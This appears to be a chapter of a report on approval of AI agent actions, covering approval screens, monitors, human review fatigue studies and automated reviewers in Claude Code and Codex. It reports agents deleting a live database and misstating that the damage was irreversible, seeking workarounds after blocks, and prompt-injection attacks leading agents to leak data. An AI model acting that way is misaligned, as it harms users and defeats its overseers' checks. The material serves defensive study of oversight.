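After the action, the harness should record what happened. UT Austin's slides call this record a receipt, and it includes who approved the action, what the last checks found, the reference numbers the outside service returned, and the observed effect. The agent's own report can be wrong, so it can't replace this record. The agent that destroyed a live database in July 2025 said nobody could undo the damage, but a restore then worked. A log of approvals is not enough either. Cloudflare's sample code logs the decision before the action runs, so the log could show who approved a payment but not whether the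 bank made it.

It also helps to know whose authority the agent used. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform where agents build and run large scientific computations on shared computers. Each agent runs under its user's account, with no privileges beyond the user's, so the facility can trace every job to a person. However, the job scheduler can't distinguish an agent's job from one the user submitted by hand. By default, users must approve each submission, even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands.

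### Refusals, changes and lasting approvals

The model receives the bookkeeper's refusal in the same way as an automatic block. Anthropic's hosted agents also receive any explanation the person gives, such as an instruction to use a test project instead of the live one. In Claude Code, if the person refuses with a comment, the agent carries on and uses the comment as guidance. If they refuse without one, the agent's turn normally ends, which is safer if the agent might look for another way to do the same thing.

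When someone approves an action and adds a comment, Claude Code runs the action first and passes on the comment after the result, according to Anthropic's documentation. Someone who answers "yes" and adds "but leave out the second invoice" has therefore approved both invoices. To change the action, they have to refuse it and say why.

LangChain lets the reviewer edit a tool call's arguments directly, which might have suited the Magentic-UI users who wanted a third answer besides yes and no. Its software adds a note to the result so that the model can take the change into account. LangChain advises keeping edits small, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool again. Reviewers can also reply in place of a tool, for instance when the agent has asked them a question. This option is unsuitable for refusals because the model receives the reply as a successful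 result, so an assistant told "don't pay this" could continue as if the payment had worked.

Most approvals cover one call, but people can often choose to extend them to later calls. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the request can show everything that the choice would allow. AWS points out that with a lasting approval, the person judges once, when granting it, instead of before each action. It recommends limiting each lasting approval to a particular command, resource or pattern of arguments, making it revocable, and never approving all future actions of a type. The firm could reasonably give a lasting approval for payments of $1,200 a month to its landlord's account, but not for payments in general.

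### When every step looks harmless

The process described so far depends on the bookkeeper being able to tell from a request whether it is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues describe a case very close to the firm's in which nobody could tell. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor summary totals only. Partway through, instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor.

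The user allows email, has approved the auditor as a recipient, and sees nothing odd in the file name. The request's arguments are accurate and will not change after approval, but the request is forbidden because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation. They distinguish it from a *local* violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone.

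One proposal is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitoring program records every tool call, without relying on the agent's account, and tracks which files the agent used to make others. The screen shows the user's original restriction word for word and the exact pending action. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approving would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement, then decides whether the effect breaks the restriction.

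That decision can take some thought because a file of permitted totals comes from the raw rows, just as a copy of them would. The reviewer may have to open the events to see whether the agent added the rows up or just copied them.

### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions (960 in total), half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. The first screen, a plain prompt, briefly described the action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third also included the user's restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant ones together.

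| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger with linked summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether the ledger improved on the log is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have had no effect on approvals. There is somewhat better evidence that people decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log.

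The fuller screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. In the earlier payment example, where one payment in a thousand is unwanted, these rates would still make the ledger worth using if it takes $1 of the bookkeeper's time per request and the plain prompt again takes 50 cents. Compared with letting payments run without approval, the plain prompt would gain the firm about $2.30 per request and the ledger about $3.80. If only one payment in 2,000 were unwanted, both would roughly break even.

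The ledger did not help in the most complicated cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short for such a chain and that a diagram might work better. Half of the requests in the study were malicious, whereas a real reviewer gets long runs of harmless ones, so the participants' catch rates are probably higher than a bookkeeper's would be.

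In this experiment the summaries on the screen were always correct. A real monitor would have to find the violations itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately, without people. At 120 points where an agent was about to break a restriction, the monitor raised an alert at 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence at six. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alerts and twice reported too little evidence. Without its memory of earlier steps, it caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations, down from 69.

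They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each went through 120 runs that contained an attack. The monitor reduced the number of runs in which unsafe actions took effect from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. With the monitor on, each model also finished four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, the monitor caught only 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every unclear case cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

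Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block the violations it can recognise and leave unclear cases to a person. This seems a better use of the bookkeeper's time than showing her everything. But a violation that the monitor misses will not appear in the summary either, and a reviewer who has come to trust the summary may stop looking for such violations.

### Approving each action, a whole plan or scheduled checkpoints

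Approving every action is tiring. One of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they would rather do the task themselves than check each step. But seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, when an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

An agent can instead present a plan for approval before it starts. Zhou and colleagues favour this for early errors, which often come from a badly explained goal. A plan would show the bookkeeper that the assistant intends to reconcile April's invoices when she meant March's. But many of the exact arguments don't exist yet. In UT Austin's example, "fix grades and notify everyone", the agent works out the students, marks and recipients only as it goes. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the user would have approved a plan to send the auditor the totals, because the raw rows got into the file later.

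Scheduled checkpoints fall in between. The agent works through several steps, then stops for a person to check the results so far. Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses the checkpoints so as to minimise the expected time to a correct result. It follows what people in the first study did when they found an error: they went back through the steps to find the first wrong one, corrected it, and had the agent redo the rest. If the person last checked step *i* and will next check step *j*, the expected time to finish, in a simplified form with constant times, is

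*C* + *A* × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *E*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*D* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *C* is the time for a check, *D* the time to inspect one step, and *R* the time to redo one. *A* is the chance that every step since the last check is correct, *E*(*m*) is the chance that the first error is at step *m*, and *V* of a step is the shortest expected time to finish from that step. The formula leaves out the time spent explaining the correction, which is the same wherever the checks are. Checking less often reduces the time spent on checks, but makes an error more likely between one check and the next and leaves more steps to inspect and redo.

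The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. For a 16-step image-editing task where each check takes 10 seconds, the model's best schedule has a checkpoint at nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, but only one at the end if the agent gets 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, checkpoints reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late.

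The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no errors, and checkpoints can only slow those runs down. The rates also came from agents available in 2025, and under the model a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. No group in the experiment checked every step, but Zhou and colleagues simulated that case and found that both very frequent and very rare checks took longer than their schedule.

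The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step. That is reasonable for matching invoices, but not for making a payment or sending an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The firm could approve the assistant's plan, check the matched invoices once or twice as the work proceeds, and require approval of the exact message and attachment before the assistant sends anything to the auditor.

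People did not always judge well when to check. Shopping had the lowest accuracy per step of the three tasks, but participants expected it to need few checks because it seemed easy, and were frustrated when the agent got it wrong.

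## How well people judge approval requests

Requiring human approval for an agent's actions protects a firm only if the person reviewing its requests refuses the ones they should. Most of the evidence on how people answer such requests comes from programmers. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the work plans it submits for approval.

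Many users may well click by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate alone is not enough to establish this, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve those too. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of requests, just 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approved everything. Both rates are higher than the one Anthropic measured.

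The figure for plans is hard to compare with this one because a user may reject a plan that is too complicated or not what they had in mind, without seeing any danger in it. The figure does show that users will refuse an agent when they have a view of their own. In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate for single actions at 93%. The rise since then could come from growing fatigue or from an agent that makes more sensible requests.

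### A test with one dangerous command

To test whether people check requests, researchers have to know which ones are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm.

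Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but part of the drop may have occurred because testers who clicked quickly got through more requests, and so made up more of the group that reached 50. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests.

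The design has a big advantage over most studies of approval because the danger was rare and came without warning, as it would at work. But the testers were paid to try out software in a throwaway environment, with none of their own files at risk, so they might reasonably have assumed that nothing there mattered. A programmer working on her company's database would probably refuse more than 13.6%. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to people, since the automated reviewer applies the same rules wherever it runs.

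The testers' task may also have been easier than real work, because they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were plainly dangerous, whereas a forged invoice looks like any other invoice. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Readers would also need the false-alarm rate to judge the result.

Willison, a programmer who often writes about agent security, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. In March, Anthropic itself had called automated review "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The experiment shows how badly ordinary reviewers can do, but provides little evidence about the best ones.

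People have done much better in studies where dangerous requests were common. One such study, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, recorded about 409,000 decisions in a timed browser game where players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands.

| Study | Share of requests that were dangerous or unwanted | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
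| scalex.dev, browser game | About 34% | About 67% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt to ledger | 50% | 45% to 76% |

These studies differ in much more than how often danger appeared. The game's players, for example, were looking for attacks, and some refused nearly everything. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Still, psychologists would expect people to do worst in the first row.

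### Why people miss dangerous requests

Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that was sometimes present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners. In both jobs, real targets appear in well under 1% of cases (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*).

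People who rarely find what they are looking for search less and need more evidence before they report a find. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare. They also decided more quickly that no target was present, and raised fewer alarms, both false and correct.

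Demanding more evidence before refusing a payment can make a reviewer right more often, but it protects money poorly. In the earlier payment example, 1 payment in 1,000 is bad, a bad one costs $10,000 and a good one saves $20. To protect the firm's money, the bookkeeper should refuse a payment if she notices a sign that is about twice as common in bad payments as in good ones. To be right as often as possible, she would wait for a sign about 1,000 times as common in bad payments.

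The exact miss rates from searching X-ray images won't apply to payment requests, because reading a request is a different task. The bookkeeper also has some advantages, such as knowing the suppliers. But she almost never finds anything wrong, so she has the same reason to stop looking as someone searching X-rays.

People also respond less to a message each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) used brain imaging to study the same decline, which appears as a weaker response in several brain areas when people see an image again. Habituation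 depends on requests looking alike, so it could affect the bookkeeper even if many of the requests were dangerous.

People also come to trust an agent that is usually right, even in cases where it may be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

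In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, physicians deferred to a language model's diagnostic suggestions even when the suggestions were wrong. An agent's request to approve a payment is likewise a suggestion that the payment should go out. Agents may also try to influence the people who review them.

Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can't tell what a request will do. The command that the game's players missed most often, "npm run analyze", looks like a routine check on a program, but it runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. In the game, that script sent data to an outside address. The agent's log showed the script just above the request, but 64.7% of players approved the request.

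*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files, so paying more attention would not have helped the user much. A few reports involved both problems.

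### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

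Practitioners can't study every request, so they use a few signs to decide which ones deserve attention. In the survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. They check less closely when the agent works in a sandbox or when similar requests have gone well before. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true figure is probably higher.

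Nearly all participants (98%) were more willing to grant read-only permissions than other kinds. This preference makes sense for preventing damage, but read-only access can still lead to leaks. Players of the browser game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that wipes a disk, but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as reading a file of passwords for a cloud service. When asked directly, 62% of practitioners said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, but they may not recognise such a request when it appears as a file name among dozens of others.

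Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily review approval requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

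Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users might both hear of more such problems and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action in the survey less carefully than other developers did. These results don't show that knowing the risks makes people careless, but they suggest that warnings alone probably won't be enough.

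Both surveys rely on people's own accounts, and people may not notice how little they read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. The results from Anthropic's testers give some reason to doubt such answers, although the testers were different people in a different setting.

Experienced users often stop answering requests and watch the agent instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let all actions run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Watching and interrupting works when an agent is editing a draft, but it is much less useful for a payment, which may go through before anyone can object.

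### What it costs to stop one dangerous action

The time that people spend on approvals depends mostly on how many harmless requests they see for each dangerous one. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous one, and *t* the time spent on each request. The average reading time for each dangerous action stopped is then

*t* / (*p* × *d*)

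Suppose the bookkeeper spends 10 seconds on each request and catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. She then approves about six dangerous actions for each one she stops. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, she reads about 7,350 requests to stop one dangerous action, which takes about 20 hours. If 1 in 20 is dangerous, she reads about 147, which takes about 25 minutes.

Ten seconds is a fair guess for a short request, since Yan's participants took about eight. The 1 in 1,000 rate is only an assumption, and a firm would have to estimate its own. Using the same catch rate in both cases probably overstates the time for the second, because people catch more when danger is common. In the first case, a catch rate of 5%, the rate late in the testers' sessions, would raise the reviewing time per catch to about 56 hours.

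At $40 an hour, 20 hours of review costs about $800. Whether that is too much depends on what the action would have done. It would be worth paying to stop a $10,000 payment to a fraudster, but not to save a file that has a backup. The $800 doesn't account for good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses or the time the agent spends waiting.

Reviewing requests becomes harder when one person supervises many agents. Anthropic says that developers already face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. If each agent makes 30 requests an hour and each answer takes 10 seconds, one agent takes up five minutes of the reviewer's hour, and twelve agents take up all of it. Over an eight-hour day, the reviewer would answer 2,880 requests, about three of them dangerous, and would stop one dangerous action every two and a half days.

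She would also reach her 50th request within the first nine minutes, and by their 50th request the testers' catch rate had fallen to about 5%. Better information would help her judge requests, but it takes longer to read. Decisions using Hossain and colleagues' ledger took about 33 seconds each, and at that rate she could keep up with only three agents. If the firm added more, she would have to read faster or leave them waiting.

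Switching between agents takes effort that this calculation leaves out. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of respondents said agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as this demanding. So a firm might save labour overall and still give its reviewers a job that few people can do well all day.

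### Which remedies help

The most direct remedy is to ask less often. To raise the share of dangerous requests among those people review from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the firm would have to remove about 98% of the harmless ones, by allowing routine actions in advance or having a model sort requests first. Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer of the financial technology company Infineo, is building agents to do this sorting. He says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that the company's coding agents can produce dozens of proposed changes a day, and that people end up approving them just to get them done.

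Showing people fewer requests saves time but doesn't guarantee better answers. Yan's participants did not refuse more overreach when they saw fewer requests, and Anthropic's testers did badly even at the start. Research on rare targets suggests that people may still judge better after sorting, because a larger share of the remaining requests would be dangerous. But the bookkeeper can't refuse a forged payment that never reaches her, so the sorting must be accurate.

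Trained reviewers should do better than novices, but experience has limits. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points for very experienced readers and 60 for inexperienced ones. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. Specific habits may help more than general caution. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The survey can't show that the habit caused the difference, but a firm could easily try it. The bookkeeper, for example, might compare each account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice.

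A second reviewer helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they would catch about 25%. Total reading time would nearly double, so the pair would spend slightly more time per stopped action than one person would. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when both see the same misleading request, and each may count on the other to read it.

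In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' mistakes overlapped with the automated reviewer's. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding their refusals to the automated reviewer's would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired person adds almost nothing to the automated reviewer, though a skilled and attentive one might add more.

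*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, and neither did forcing people to answer more slowly. The second result counts against simply making people wait before they can click "approve". A delay might still stop some automatic clicks, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can miss rare targets partly out of a habit of giving the same response. But people can spend the extra seconds waiting instead of reading. The fuller screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took longer and led to fewer unsafe approvals, but they also gave people more to read.

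Only one method worked for Wolfe and colleagues. They added short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Approval software could do something similar with test requests, which are fake dangerous actions that the harness shows to the reviewer but never runs. To make 1 request in 20 dangerous, the firm would add about 50 fakes to every 1,000 real requests. At 10 seconds each, reviewers would spend about eight extra minutes reading them.

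Test requests are unlikely to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a stubborn tendency to miss rare targets. In breast screening, adding test cases did not find more cancers than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Test requests would cost far less than a second bookkeeper, but they would need to resemble real attacks. If every test were a $90,000 payment to an unknown company, the bookkeeper might learn to catch only those.

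Test requests also let the firm measure how often its own reviewer catches bad requests. If the bookkeeper refused only six of 40 realistic fakes, her catch rate would be about 15%, which would be too low to justify asking her in the earlier payment example.

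## Automated reviewers in place of a person

If the bookkeeper catches only 15% of bad requests, asking her protects the firm only slightly more than letting the agent run everything without asking. The firm could instead have a second model approve or reject the requests. The best-documented automated reviewer is in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic presented in March 2026 as a middle ground between having a person approve every action and switching off the checks. OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex a month later.

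### Which actions get a review

Most actions never reach auto mode's reviewer. The harness first applies the user's standing rules. It then runs, without review, anything that only reads data and any edit to a file in the project folder. Anthropic exempted these edits because programmers normally keep earlier versions of their files and can inspect the changes later. The reviewer checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

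The exemption for file edits can leave many actions unreviewed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks. Of the agent's 253 changes, 93 were file edits that skipped review. In tasks about clearing out old experiment files, the agent often edited the records directly when the expected command was unavailable, and 92.9% of the actions that should have been stopped went ahead.

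According to Anthropic's documentation as of late November 2026, the harness sends some file edits to the reviewer even when the files are inside the project folder, such as changes to the agent's own settings. If a command would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, the harness asks the person and refuses the command if they don't answer within two minutes.

### What the reviewer reads

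The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user agreed to it earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. If a planted note leads the agent to send bank statements to a stranger, the reviewer doesn't receive the note, but it can still tell from the user's messages that the user didn't ask for this.

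The drawback of this protection is that when an agent asks to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. Anthropic's engineers accepted this, partly because the reviewer caught less overreach in their tests when it also received the explanations and results. They then tried also withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

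The harness has since begun to supply some facts it collects itself. It checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether the destination is public before an upload of code. A separate program scans tool results for prompt injection before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious, so an attacker has to get past both the scan and the reviewer.

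The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by its effect, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the script does. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorised until the user authorises it. Anthropic also supplies a list of actions to block, which it changes over time and users can extend. In March the reviewer blocked changes sent straight to a project's main version, but by November it allowed them by default.

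### A quick check and a slower one

The reviewer makes up to two checks, using the same model and almost the same text. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the action is flagged, the model makes a second check, reasoning step by step before deciding. The second check can only release flagged actions, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the first check missed.

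Anthropic measured both stages in March:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose the reviewer evaluates 10,000 actions, ten of which are overreach. The first check alone would stop about nine of the ten, along with about 850 harmless actions. Both checks together would stop about eight, along with about 40 harmless ones. Adding the second check therefore lets through roughly one more bad action but stops about 800 fewer harmless ones.

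Those refusals matter because auto mode hands control back to the person after 20 blocks in a session. Harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 reviews at a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. With only the first check, long sessions would soon return to the approval requests that auto mode was meant to replace.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses out of 52 actions, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

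### How vague consent gets through

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this to cover a command that overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The same thing could happen if the bookkeeper wrote "sort out the duplicate invoices" and the assistant proposed to delete 40 of them. The engineers tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix they found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

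Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard for lifting a block. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch to overwrite. The permission then covers one action, unless the user says it should continue to apply.

Users can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before it publishes anything. The reviewer blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. But it finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the ban, as it removed Summer Yue's instruction not to touch her inbox. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any ban that must stay in force.

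A clear request from the user strongly influences the reviewer's decision. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's own message contained the instruction for it. Users therefore shouldn't rely on the reviewer to stop their own bad orders. However, Anthropic says it designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request.

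### What happens after a refusal

After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to finish its task. In one example from the work of Anthropic's own staff, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the user has to step in. Anthropic's engineers described this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. In March, unattended sessions ended when they reached the limit, because there was nobody to ask. By November, they carried on, with the blocked action still refused. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

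An agent can hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions from the first, so they would look like a user's request to a reviewer. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the handoff, while it is still clear that no person asked for it. It also reviews the second agent's work at the end, but still returns flagged work to the first agent, with a warning attached.

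### The evidence Anthropic published in August

When Anthropic made auto mode a default in August, it relied heavily on the experiment in which the reviewer caught 89% of dangerous commands and paid testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic published three other results.

The first came from real use in May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis, and had a model score each one for the severity of any harm and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

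The result is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. People chose their own settings and probably used them for different work. Anthropic tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities to damage a live system. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would look smaller.

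Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week trial. It shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

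The result on unseen attacks is stronger evidence than the combined figure, which includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on. If the reviewer originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would have missed about 8% after the changes. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for the improved version, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall, harmless ones included.

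For the last test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

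The zero success rate is limited evidence that the reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on them succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. For Codex, the rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds, but full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Even if they were independent, 720 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, and these attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the current one.

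### How Codex's reviewer differs

Codex first relies on a sandbox, in which the agent can normally read files, edit those in one folder and run local commands, without network access. A request goes to the reviewer only when the agent wants to do something outside these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to answer only three times.

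OpenAI made the opposite choice to Anthropic about what its reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically gets tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as doing so changes nothing. This makes it better able to check whose job the agent is about to cancel, but also exposes it to text written by an attacker.

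Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can choose a refused action and approve one retry. The retry goes through the reviewer again, with the user's approval attached, and the reviewer can still refuse it.

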